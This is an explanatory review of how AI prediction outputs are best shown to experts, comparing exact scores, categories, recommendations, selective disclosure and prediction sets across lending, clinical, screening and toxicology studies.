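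The details fit the theory. In most cases Dreyfuss and Hoong asked for the specialist's own estimate before showing the model's signal, to see how each person combined the two. Most specialists approved when their final estimate was above 50%, as they should have, so the mistakes were in the estimates, which gave too much weight to the specialists' own reading of the application. With the cut-off at 50, specialists tended to follow the message when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and to ignore it outside that range. When the model's score was between 34 and 66, accuracy was 66% with the message, compared with 58% with the exact score. This was the largest improvement. For higher and lower scores, the improvement was about 3 points.

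Another test gave the specialists a puzzle in which they estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had flagged it, and again after an equally reliable AI system had. About a quarter of them showed an above-average tendency to give the AI more weight than the human. These people were right 74% of the time whether they saw the exact score or the cut-off at 50. The others improved from 69% with the score to 75% with the cut-off. So the category seems to have helped people who were making too little use of the model, and there is no sign that it helped those who already relied on it.

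### Time, preferences and personal cut-offs

The specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the cut-off at 50, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the exact score. That would save five minutes a day for someone who reviews 100 applications daily.

At the end, the specialists chose what help to have with two more decisions. The largest group, 69 people, chose the exact score, while 45 chose a yes or no based on a cut-off they set themselves and 35 chose no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong emphasise that more than half wanted something less than the exact score, but this majority includes the people who wanted no AI.

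The amounts they would pay favour the category somewhat more. People who chose the yes or no would give up 3.8 cents of each ten-cent bonus to see it, while people who chose the exact score would give up 2.5 cents to see that. Oddly, this second group would have paid slightly more, 3.1 cents, for the yes or no. People's preferences also didn't reliably match what helped them perform best. Of the specialists who had done best with one of the yes or no signals, half chose the exact score. Many of those who wanted a yes or no asked for a cut-off above 50, perhaps because lenders often train their staff to look for clearly good applicants.

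Since officers differ so much in how they use a signal, a lender might do better with a different cut-off for each. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from each specialist's decisions how that person weighed the model against their own judgement. Because each person made only ten decisions in each condition, they also used the behaviour of similar specialists. They then simulated how each person would decide on 1,000 new applications. In the simulation, they kept 55% of the specialists at a cut-off of 50, moved 30% to 70 and 15% to 30, and predicted an average gain of 2.5 points.

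That gain is a prediction that depends on the model of each person being right. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial to test it. They planned to have 200 to 300 loan specialists make a first set of decisions, then give half of them personal cut-offs and the rest either the universal cut-off or one of the signals that had worked best in the first stage. Even if the gain is real, personal cut-offs could lead two officers in the same branch to see "yes" and "no" for the same applicant.

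### More digits than the model can support

Another argument for categories is that an exact value often looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a model gives two applicants 61% and 64%, and training it on another sample of the same size would typically move each estimate by 4 points. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the typical error in the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, almost twice the 3-point difference itself. The probability that the applicant at 64% is actually safer is then only about 70%.

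A loan officer who sees predictions of 61% and 64% side by side may well look for a reason to treat the applicants differently, and exact figures can also be more persuasive than they deserve to be. If the screen shows "medium" for both, the officer won't see the 3-point difference. It would take a long time to learn from repayment records whether that difference is real. If applicants at the two values were equally likely to repay, a lender with records for 200 applicants at each value would still see a gap of 3 points or more over half the time. With 2,000 at each value, it would see one about one time in twenty, but few lenders or hospitals have that many cases at a single value.

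The argument supports dropping unnecessary digits more than it supports using broad bands. Rounding both estimates to "about 60%" also removes the false contrast, and still distinguishes these applicants from one at 45%. Bands can make the problem worse, because a cut-off at 62% would give one applicant a "no" and the other a "yes" when they are only 3 points apart. If the lender has money for only one more loan, a 70% chance of ranking two applicants correctly is useful.

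### Deciding on the gist

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, suggests that people turn numbers into categories anyway. In this theory, people who read a number store both the exact figure and its gist, or what it means to them. Someone who hears that an operation has a 2% risk of stroke may remember both "2%" and "unlikely, but it could happen to me". Adults usually base decisions on the simplest gist that separates their options, and the theory predicts that they rely on gist more as they gain experience. If a surgeon is going to reduce 28% to "worth operating" or "not worth operating", a designer who knows the right threshold can show the category directly, so that the surgeon doesn't draw the line in the wrong place.

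But the theory does not imply that the designer should hide the number. The gist of a number depends on the decision, and the expert may know more about the decision than the designer does. For example, 28% is high for a risk of cancer but low for a chance of conceiving. A designer who supplies the wrong category makes it harder for the expert to form the right one.

Experience may also make finer distinctions useful. Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2026) studied how share prices react when a company's profits differ from forecasts in *Coarse categories in a complex world*. Returns depended more closely on the size of the difference when investors had often seen differences of about that size. If experts are similar, a loan officer with thousands of past cases may find an exact prediction such as 63% more useful than a new colleague does.

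General practitioners (GPs) and patients both have mixed views on how much detail they need when they discuss risk. For *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 GPs in England and 23 people who had experienced depression, partly about a possible model to predict relapse. Some in both groups thought that low, medium and high were enough. One patient said that people "glaze over" when they hear that they have a 63% chance of something, and a GP thought that more than three levels would only confuse everyone. Another patient doubted that anybody could put an exact number on mental health. This doubt is reasonable, because Moriarty and colleagues note that models of depression relapse have had limited success so far.

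However, most of the GPs found broad categories vague and thought it important to give patients a figure if they asked. Many people in both groups preferred "one in ten" to "10%", and everyone found pictures of the risk useful. Patients accepted traffic-light colours, although some worried about how a red rating would affect someone already anxious. Moriarty and colleagues recommend that models produce both numbers and categories, so that the doctor and patient can choose.

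The interviews were mostly about what to tell patients, not what to show doctors. A GP who sees only "low" has no figure to give a patient who asks for one. The GPs also described using borderline results from the QRISK calculator to start a conversation about whether the patient would rather change their lifestyle or take a drug. They couldn't do this with a yes or no, which would hide that a result is borderline.

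### When the expert has nothing to add

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment had no private information. A computer that approved everyone with a prediction above 50% would therefore have been right 82% of the time, 8 points more than the specialists with the best display. The paper's own fact-checking experiment, where participants did have information to add, found no advantage for bands.

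Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that liability keeps lenders from removing the human. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the lender has to defend its decision in court, which is harder if nobody can explain how the software produced its answer. They cite a class action against Wells Fargo over the bank's credit-scoring algorithm. The bank's defence is that the algorithm only sorts applications by risk, so that more experienced staff handle the riskier ones.

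This explains well why mortgage lenders still employ underwriters, but it does not show that the law requires them to. US law against lending discrimination also covers credit cards and car loans, which lenders now largely automate. It is also somewhat inconsistent to keep a person for accountability and then choose a display because it gets that person to follow the model more often. If the officer has nothing to add, the improvement comes entirely from the officer interfering less.

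Experts with private information have a stronger claim to the final decision, but they also lose more when they see a band instead of the number, as the doctor with the knee patients did. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for such experts, and they have begun experiments in which the human sees an interview that isn't given to the model. Those experiments have no results yet, so the evidence for categories comes from people who would have done best by copying the model.

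It is also unclear whether the specialists benefited from the category or from what was in effect a recommendation. Because both kinds of error counted equally, "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" amounted to "approve", and Agarwal and colleagues note that such a signal can be read that way. None of the five conditions showed the specialists the exact score together with this message, as in "58, above the cut-off of 50". Such a condition would have shown whether they benefited from not seeing the number or only from knowing which side of the threshold it was on.

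## The case for showing a recommendation, or showing nothing unless it helps

A loan officer who sees a probability of 63% still has to work out whether to approve the loan. A designer can work this out in advance and show "approve" or "decline" instead. People who favour this approach argue that experts may lack the time or knowledge to turn a probability into an action. A related view is that every output takes up some of an expert's attention, so the screen should show an output only if it improves decisions.

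Two studies at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands used the same model, first without a recommendation and then with one, so they come closer than the loan experiment to isolating the effect of advice.

### One model for nausea, shown two ways

The model estimates the probability that a patient will feel sick or vomit in the 24 hours after surgery under general anaesthetic. It uses seven facts, including the patient's age, sex, smoking status and history of sickness after operations. Anaesthetists can lower the risk with preventive drugs, and can combine several for patients at high risk.

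Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) compare the two studies in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*. The earlier one was a randomised trial of an assistive format, with 79 anaesthetists who treated over 12,000 patients. Some anaesthetists attended training sessions and saw each patient's probability on the screen throughout the operation, but nobody told them how many drugs a given probability called for. The others worked as usual.

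Seeing the predicted probability changed what anaesthetists prescribed. For the tenth of patients at highest risk, with a predicted probability of 59% or more, anaesthetists who saw it used about 1.5 preventive measures on average, compared with 1.0 under usual care. For the tenth at lowest risk, they used slightly fewer than under usual care. But the trial found no clear benefit for patients. Overall, 41% of patients whose anaesthetists saw the prediction were sick, compared with 43% under usual care, and their odds of sickness were 0.97 times those under usual care, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.10.

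For the later study, the hospital showed a recommended treatment, based largely on international guidelines, alongside the probability. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,483 inpatients before and after this change. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients half a drug more on average, and the odds of sickness fell to 0.60 times their earlier level (margin of error 0.43 to 0.83). If half the patients in a group would otherwise have been sick, that reduction would lower the share to about 38%. For high-risk patients, the odds fell further, to 0.45 times their earlier level.

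The comparison favours the directive format, but the later study was not randomised, so other changes in the hospital could have contributed to the difference. Of its 42 attending physicians, 34 had also been in the trial and had received its results, which may in itself have led them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation is the likely cause, because prescribing and sickness both changed most for the patients at highest risk.

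It is harder to explain why similar increases in prescribing went with no visible benefit in the trial but a large benefit in the other study. In the trial, the tenth of patients at highest risk received about half a drug more on average, yet 68% of them were sick, compared with 69% under usual care. If each drug lowers the risk by a quarter, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial, the figure should have fallen to about 60%. Perhaps the recommendation spread the extra drugs over more patients or led to better combinations. Part of the improvement may also have been unrelated to the screen.

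The recommendation also showed anaesthetists how many drugs the guidelines suggest at each level of risk, which the probability alone did not. An anaesthetist who sees 60% and doesn't know this has to guess how many to give. The probability stayed on the screen next to the recommendation, so the Utrecht studies support adding a recommendation to an exact value more than they support replacing the value.

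### Why the number alone was hard to use

After the trial, the Utrecht researchers interviewed eight of the anaesthetists and surveyed all 57 whose patients they had analysed. *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2015) describes three obstacles. Anaesthetists did not consider nausea very important compared with other complications. They usually decided about preventive drugs by intuition. The model also did not weigh the drugs' benefits against their side effects, so the anaesthetists had to do that themselves.

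One resident said, "in my mind, I am not actually calculating the risk". Interviewees who had seen the probabilities during the trial said they had used them but could not explain how. They expected to follow a recommendation most of the time if the screen included one. Interviewees who had never seen the probabilities thought a recommendation would add little. With only eight interviews, this contrast may not mean much, but it suggests that people underestimate how hard a probability is to use until they try.

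Changing the format can remove only some of these obstacles. A recommendation saves an anaesthetist from having to interpret a 60% risk of nausea, but it doesn't make nausea matter more to someone who is watching a patient's blood pressure. Kappen and colleagues also accept that a probability alone can be useful to people who already think in probabilities when making the decision.

### A few instructions in breast screening

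Breast screening provides much larger tests of a model that gives instructions. In Germany, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software marked the scans it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, though radiologists still read every scan. If a radiologist judged a scan to be clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look. The software gave no advice on the scans in between.

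In *Nationwide real world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They did this without recalling more women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it), and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer (17.9% compared with 14.9%). The main weakness is that the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the two groups of scans may have differed in other ways.

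The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with AI or the usual two readings. Its software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas.

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's latest results, from January 2026, therefore count cancers found between screenings, many of which might have been caught earlier. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that screening with AI misses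 many more of these cancers.

The two studies show that a few simple instructions can give busy experts much of a model's benefit. Neither study had a group of radiologists who saw an exact probability for each scan, so they don't establish that instructions work better than a finer display. MASAI saved much of its time by sending most scans to one reader instead of two, which didn't require radiologists to interpret the model's output.

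### Showing an output only where it helps

In PRAIM, the software gave no advice about scans in the middle of the range. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, develop a general method for deciding when to show an output, which they call selective disclosure. For a case with features x, let r₀(x) be the average error that people make without the output and r₁(x) the average error they make with it. The value of showing the output is then

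VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

The screen should show the output when this value is positive, because the output then helps, and show nothing when it is negative. If the output can appear only so often, perhaps because it comes from an expensive test, it should appear for the cases with the largest positive values.

For example, suppose people misjudge 30% of one kind of email when they decide alone and 20% when they see the model's answer, so showing it lowers their error rate by 10 percentage points. For another kind, they misjudge 10% alone and 15% with the answer, so showing it raises their error rate by 5 points. By Blackwell's result, seeing the answer would never raise the error rate of a reader who combined evidence correctly. Selective disclosure is meant for readers who combine evidence incorrectly, and it doesn't alter the answers it shows.

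A person can judge a case for the first time only once, either with help or without it. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore used cases that some people had judged alone and others had judged with the output. They trained models on these cases to predict the error with and without the output, then subtracted one prediction from the other. The models also had to account for the possibility that advice helps people recognise fraudulent emails but misleads them about legitimate ones.

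In one test, people correctly told fraudulent emails from legitimate ones about 79% of the time alone and 76% of the time when they always saw the model's answer. Showing the answer for at most 30% of the emails, chosen by the method, raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler rule, which showed the answer whenever the model was unsure, never did better than showing nothing. That rule selects difficult emails, where the model's answer does not necessarily help.

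In another test, people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories. They were right about 77% of the time on their own and 85% when they always saw a prediction set. With selective disclosure they reached 86%, but they still saw the set for up to 90% of the pictures, so there is little to gain from hiding an output that usually helps.

These results come from recorded decisions, but Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two live studies with 545 people, in which either the method or the participant decided when to show the output. With the pictures, people were right 80% of the time when the method chose and 77% when they chose themselves. With the emails, the difference was not significant (82% and 83%). Neither study included people who always or never saw the output, so neither tests whether selective disclosure beats those simpler policies in practice.

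The result with emails may be weaker partly because people followed the advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it but only 85% of the time when they had not. If they had always followed the unrequested advice, their accuracy would have been 85%. But people who ask for advice presumably want it, so the gap does not prove that unrequested advice is less persuasive.

An expert may also draw conclusions when the software shows nothing. A radiologist who knows that it raises an alert about very suspicious scans can be mildly reassured when no alert appears. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study this problem for software that points out a few facts in a file without predicting or recommending anything. Some readers consider why the software chose those facts, while others take the facts at face value. A selection designed for the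 first kind of reader can work very badly for the second, so Guo and Spiess suggest designing for the second.

In a simulation with about 1,500 homes, a simulated reader who took facts at face value judged each home better from ten facts chosen for that home than from all 43 available facts, because some true facts were misleading without the right context. No real people took part, but showing selected facts has an advantage over showing a recommendation, because a manager who sees the most relevant lines of a job application can check them and combine them with private information.

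### A signal to look closely

Software can also alert an expert that a decision is important without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such alerts with recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. At some critical moments in a game, players saw either the best move or only a message that the moment was critical. In other games they had no help.

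Showing players the best move and signalling them to pay attention both improved results. Seeing the best move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After the signal, they played better in the following moves too. For expert players, the signal gave over 70% of the benefit of the recommended move. Weaker players gained less from it, presumably because they often couldn't find a good move even when they knew it mattered.

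Chess suits both kinds of signal unusually well because the software is almost always right about which moments are critical, and the players have no information about the position that the software lacks. A hospital alert with many false alarms would be less useful. But a doctor with private information might gain more than a chess player from a signal to look closely, since the doctor can find things that weren't in the model's data.

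Following a recommendation may also do more harm afterward when later decisions build on earlier ones. A chess player who follows a move without understanding it has to continue from an unfamiliar position. An intensive care doctor who follows a treatment plan without understanding it faces much the same problem four hours later, whereas a loan officer moves on to another applicant. Poulidis and colleagues suggest that loan officers could still lose the habit of thinking for themselves, though their experiment did not test this.

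### When the advice is poor

Recommendations are riskier when the model performs worst on the cases where experts most want help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, following the model was associated with better outcomes than following the original doctors. This advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

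Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States up to six complex cases each. Some saw only the treatment the model ranked best. Others saw a few options to consider or a few to avoid. The researchers had expected these lists to leave more room for independent thought. Each physician also judged one case without AI. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and the table shows how often physicians chose one with the top rating.

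| What the physician saw | Top-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | (not applicable) |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Showing physicians a single recommendation led to clearly better decisions than showing them which options to avoid. Its advantage over no AI was not statistically significant, and the other two formats made hardly any difference or did slightly worse. The result is still surprising because the recommendations were poor, and physicians who saw them did far better than they would have by following them.

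This seems to be partly because physicians adjusted the advice. When it was poor, 39% of them chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different choice of blood pressure drugs. About 26% of unaided physicians chose one of these neighbouring treatments for the same cases. These treatments were much more likely to have the top rating than those further away. Several physicians said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. By contrast, some of those who saw options to consider were frustrated by conflicting suggestions, and 23 who saw options to avoid would have preferred to be told what to do.

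But the recommendation also pulled physicians towards bad plans. Those who saw it chose exactly the recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% of unaided physicians. Sivaraman and colleagues found no sign that this effect was weaker when the advice was poor. A hospital that recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected each recommendation would miss much of its influence, because it would count a doctor who gave the recommended fluids but changed the drugs as having rejected it.

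Clinicians in emergency medicine have less time for such adjustments. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 doctors and other clinicians to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, within about two minutes per case. The participants had no AI for some cases. For others, a screen summarised the patient's condition as the report came in, and for the rest it also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

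The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI. However, the recommendation did not significantly improve on the summary alone, and it is hard to credit with the improvement because participants settled most of their answers before it appeared. With this display, those early answers were already right 64% of the time, compared with 56% without AI. When the recommendation was correct, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing it in only 15 of 306 decisions. These switches may account for part of the improvement, but the rest probably came from the summary, differences between the cases or chance.

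Participants disagreed strongly about the recommendations. Eighteen took them into account, often as a check on what they had already decided, and twelve ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of overruling the software, and a junior surgeon expected to be afraid to contradict it. But in earlier interviews for the same project, a physician complained that "medium risk" didn't answer the essential question: "is it recommended, or is it not?"

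### Room to think, or something to do

Two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia, have long used a score based on vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to detect patients who are getting worse. Ward staff must respond to each level of the score in a particular way, from checking the patient more often to calling the emergency team immediately. Together the hospitals had about 192,000 alerts in 2019.

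*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) draws on accounts from eight nurses and seven doctors. All the experienced nurses and some of the doctors thought that staff were learning to react to the score instead of asking what was wrong with the patient. Several nurses had seen colleagues suspect that a patient was deteriorating but do nothing because the score was below the threshold. Conversely, a junior doctor described nurses having to call at night about a patient who felt fine, because the patient's blood pressure, normally 95, had dropped to 89, just under the alert threshold of 90.

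The staff wanted to examine a patient, think of possible causes and then use the score to test their ideas. Some warned that an alert naming a diagnosis, such as sepsis, could lead people to overlook something more obvious. The doctors would have preferred the probability of a specific event to a score they saw as arbitrary. The nurses were more interested in recommended responses, perhaps because they receive the alert and pass it on, while the doctors decide on treatment.

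Many of these complaints are about having to respond, not about receiving advice. Unlike the anaesthetists in Utrecht, the ward nurses could not ignore their recommendations. The decisions also differ, because a high risk of nausea calls for drugs that anaesthetists already know, while a high score on a ward means only that something is wrong. Blythe and colleagues similarly suggest that the Utrecht researchers favoured a more directive format because their model was meant to help doctors prescribe an effective treatment in time.

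Staff at Singapore General Hospital had the opposite complaint. Since 2023 the hospital has used a model that estimates, before an operation, the risk that a patient will die within 30 days or need more than a day in intensive care. Thai (2026) reports on interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it. They thought it could help with ambiguous cases, but in routine ones its general risk estimate added little to what they already knew. They were also unsure what to do about a given result, or whose job it was to do it. Using the model had become more a procedure to complete than part of patient care, and one of the study's main recommendations is to give staff clear directives.

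Both studies recorded what staff wanted but didn't test whether it would help, so they don't show that directives would improve care in Singapore or that more freedom would improve it in Brisbane. Experts' preferences can be a poor guide to what helps, as they were for many of the loan specialists.

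## The case for fitting the format to the decision

The doctors and nurses in Brisbane wanted different things from the same score because they had different jobs. People who think no format is best in general would expect this. They would start with the decision a particular reader has to make, then show as much detail as that decision needs and the model can support.

### What Robert wanted to know

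Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who studies health communication at the University of Michigan, set out a taxonomy in 2013 that orders risk messages by precision. In the Institute of Medicine's *Health Literacy and Numeracy* (2014), he illustrates it with Robert, a fictional middle-aged man with high blood pressure. Robert uses an online calculator to find out whether his risk of cardiovascular disease is high, and it gives him a ten-year risk of 14.52%. This may be the best estimate medicine can offer, but Robert still doesn't know whether his risk is high.

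The simplest messages in the taxonomy name something that could happen, and the most precise give the amount by which a treatment would change the probability. The table applies the taxonomy to Robert, with invented figures.

| Robert's question | What he needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Could this happen to me? | A possibility | "High blood pressure can lead to a heart attack" |
| Should I see a doctor soon? | A category | "High risk" |
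| Am I worse off than other men my age? | A comparison | "Above average" |
| Is a statin worth taking? | Two probabilities | "15 in 100 without the drug, 11 in 100 with it" |

Zikmund-Fisher argues against giving everybody the most precise message because people tend to ignore a number they have nothing to compare with. For example, one blood sugar measure varies little between people, so lowering it from 9.3% to 8.3% is a big improvement, but someone with diabetes may not know that. In a talk that IHA's *Why Are You Giving Me This Number?* summarises, he suggests marking the "harm anchor", the point at which somebody needs to act. Lab reports usually show the normal range instead, but a result can be well outside that range without requiring action.

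This argument is about patients, but experts can also lack a standard of comparison when a score is new to them. A cardiologist would know at once what 14.52% means. The anaesthetists in Utrecht understood what a 60% risk of nausea was but didn't know how many drugs to give for it.

The best kind of number also depends on the question. In *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) recommend percentages for comparing the chances of two separate events, such as relief with a drug and relief with a placebo. They recommend counts for explaining what a positive test means. For example, out of 10,000 people, 30 have bowel cancer. Of those 30, 15 test positive, and so do 300 of the people without cancer. The counts make it fairly easy to see that only 15 of the 315 people who test positive, or about 5%, have cancer, which is much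 harder to work out from three percentages.

Sometimes two people with different needs read the same prediction. *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* reports on English GPs whose software estimates the probability that a patient has cancer, with 3% as the threshold for an urgent referral. The GPs disagreed about whether the number was meant for them or for the patient. Some thought patients had a right to it, while others found that patients got "hung up on numbers". A GP mainly needs to know whether the risk is above 3%, but the patient needs to take the appointment seriously without assuming the worst, and "3%" alone may not achieve that.

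### Precision the model can support

Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products advises them to match the precision of the numbers on the screen to the precision of the system's performance. Designers should ask the model's developers how precise the model is, find out what precision is normal in the field, and show only numbers that bear directly on the user's task. If the system often makes mistakes, they should use rounded numbers, ranges or words such as "about". Microsoft warns that overly precise numbers lead users to expect too much of a system, and that overly rough ones lead them to underestimate it.

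On this advice, the calculator would at least drop Robert's two decimal places. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* gives a more extreme example, in which one website puts a 55-year-old woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer at 2.1% and another puts it at 5.05399%. When two models disagree by a factor of more than two, the last five digits are meaningless. People also find whole numbers more believable and remember them better. Extra digits may make a risk more worrying too, but Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found only one result to support this and rate the evidence as weak. All this research is on the public, and experts may be less affected by decimals.

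The two principles conflict when a decision needs more precision than the model has. Neither rounding the number nor replacing it with a category solves that problem. Toxicology is a good example because the same models produce both an exact value and a class, and regulators need each for a different purpose.

### A lethal dose and a warning label

Regulators usually measure how toxic a chemical is by its LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half the animals in a test. A lower LD50 means a more toxic chemical. The Collaborative Acute Toxicity Modeling Suite (CATMoS) predicts the LD50 for rats from a chemical's structure, so that companies might not need to test the chemical on them. According to *Free and open-source QSAR-ready workflow for automated standardization of chemical structures*, 35 research groups built 139 models for the project with data on 11,992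 chemicals. The models predict the LD50, two sets of hazard classes, and whether a chemical is "very toxic" or "non-toxic".

A pesticide label only needs to give the toxicity class, because somebody about to open the container has no use for the exact lethal dose. *Pesticide Exposure, Safety Issues, and Risk Assessment Indicators* lists the words that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses. A pesticide with an LD50 below 50 is labeled "DANGER", one between 50 and 500 is labeled "WARNING", and one between 500 and 5,000 is labeled "CAUTION". Above 5,000, "CAUTION" is optional.

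But the EPA also uses the LD50 in environmental risk assessment, as *Evaluation of in silico model predictions for mammalian acute oral toxicity* (2024) explains, and the toxicity class is not enough for that. Pesticides with LD50s of 60 and 450 mg/kg both carry the word "WARNING". If a vole eats enough sprayed grass to take in 45 mg/kg, it has taken in three-quarters of the LD50 for the first pesticide, but only a tenth of the LD50 for the second.

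A class is also hard to reuse. *SAR and QSAR modeling of a large collection of LD50 rat acute* compares the EPA's cut-offs with the 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 used by the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), an international labelling scheme. Chemicals with LD50s of 200 and 400 are in the same EPA class but different GHS classes, so a company that had kept only the EPA class could not fill in the GHS label. GHS classes lose detail too. In *Workflow for predictive risk assessments of UVCBs*, a study of variable mixtures made with metals and petroleum acids, the GHS model put every chemical in one class, although their predicted LD50s ranged from 2,000 to 9,011.

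For the two outputs, the National Toxicology Program (2021) reports balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model correctly includes a chemical in a class and how often it correctly excludes one. The table compares CATMoS, on chemicals it was not trained on, with repeated animal tests.

| Output | CATMoS | Repeated animal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic, or not | 84% | 81% |
| Non-toxic, or not | 78% | 89% |
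| EPA's four classes | 74% | 82% |
| GHS's five classes | 74% | 79% |

The programme concludes that the predictions are as good as repeating the animal test. These figures support that conclusion only for identifying very toxic chemicals, although the gap for the GHS classes is small.

The predicted LD50 is less precise than it looks. It is typically off by a factor of about two or three, and animal tests typically disagree with each other by as much. A prediction of 450 is therefore compatible with values from 150 to 1,350, which could mean either "WARNING" or "CAUTION". A prediction of 1,600 is compatible with values from about 530 to 4,800, all of which mean "CAUTION". For the label, the error matters only near a cut-off. For the vole it always matters, but an assessor who knows the dose to within a factor of three can still do a rough calculation, while one who knows only "WARNING" must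 allow for a factor of ten.

In August 2024, the EPA was evaluating CATMoS as a replacement for animal studies, and JD Supra (2024) reports that its pesticide office had compared the predictions with animal results for registered pesticides. Two years later the agency adopted a simpler method for some pesticide products, the GHS mixtures equation, according to Painting & Coating Industry's *EPA Adds Non-Animal Methods to Chemical and Pesticide Reviews* (2026). The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Physicians Committee Secures Policy Change to End Animal Testing* (2026) adds that manufacturers who use it can skip the oral test on animals. The equation works out the LD50 of a product, D, from the LD50 of each ingredient, Dᵢ, and the percentage of the product that the ingredient makes up, cᵢ:

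100 / D = Σ cᵢ / Dᵢ

Suppose 20% of a product is an ingredient with an LD50 of 150 and the rest is harmless. If D is the product's LD50, then 100/D = 20/150, so D is 750 and the label is "CAUTION". If the manufacturer knew only that the ingredient was in the "WARNING" class, its LD50 could be anything from 50 to 500, so D could be anything from 250 to 2,500 and the label could be either "WARNING" or "CAUTION". So even when the final output is a class, calculating it requires doses.

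The equation is not very accurate. In an analysis the EPA completed in 2021, its predictions matched animal tests on the four classes only 55% of the time. Agreement rose to 82% when the analysts merged everything with an LD50 above 500 into one group. The increase doesn't mean the equation improved, because merging classes can never lower agreement. But the merged classes differ only in whether "CAUTION" is compulsory, so merging them removes almost no information that a label needs.

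### Ranges and prediction sets

Unlike a band, whose edges are the same for every case, a range or a prediction set varies from case to case and gets wider when the prediction is less certain. It therefore gives the expert some of the detail of an exact value without overstating the certainty. The loan applicants' prediction sets in the opening section were reliable only if the model's probabilities were calibrated. Conformal prediction, the most common method for building these sets, avoids that assumption by checking the model against past cases.

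Suppose a clinic has a model that classifies rashes as eczema, psoriasis or ringworm. The designer takes nine past cases that the model was not trained on and records the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis in each. From highest to lowest, they are 95%, 90%, 85%, 75%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The designer wants lists that contain the correct diagnosis at least 80% of the time, and so uses the eighth figure, 30%, as the cutoff. Each new patient's list then includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

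To see why this works, add a new patient to the nine old ones. If all ten are the same kind of case, the probability that the model gives to the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. There is an 80% chance that it ranks in the top eight, and if it does, it is at least 30% and the true diagnosis is on the list. With n past cases and a target of 1 − α, the designer uses the figure whose rank is

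k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A target of 90% gives the ninth figure, so the lists then include everything at 10% or more.

| Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | List at 80% | List at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 12% | 6% | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis |
| 48% | 40% | 12% | Eczema, psoriasis | All three |
| 46% | 5% | 49% | Eczema, ringworm | Eczema, ringworm |

A list's usefulness depends on the treatments as well as its length. Steroid creams treat both eczema and psoriasis but can make ringworm worse. A doctor who sees "eczema, psoriasis" can start treatment, while one who sees "eczema, ringworm" should test the skin first. Raising the target to 90% adds ringworm to the second list, so a stronger guarantee can make a decision harder.

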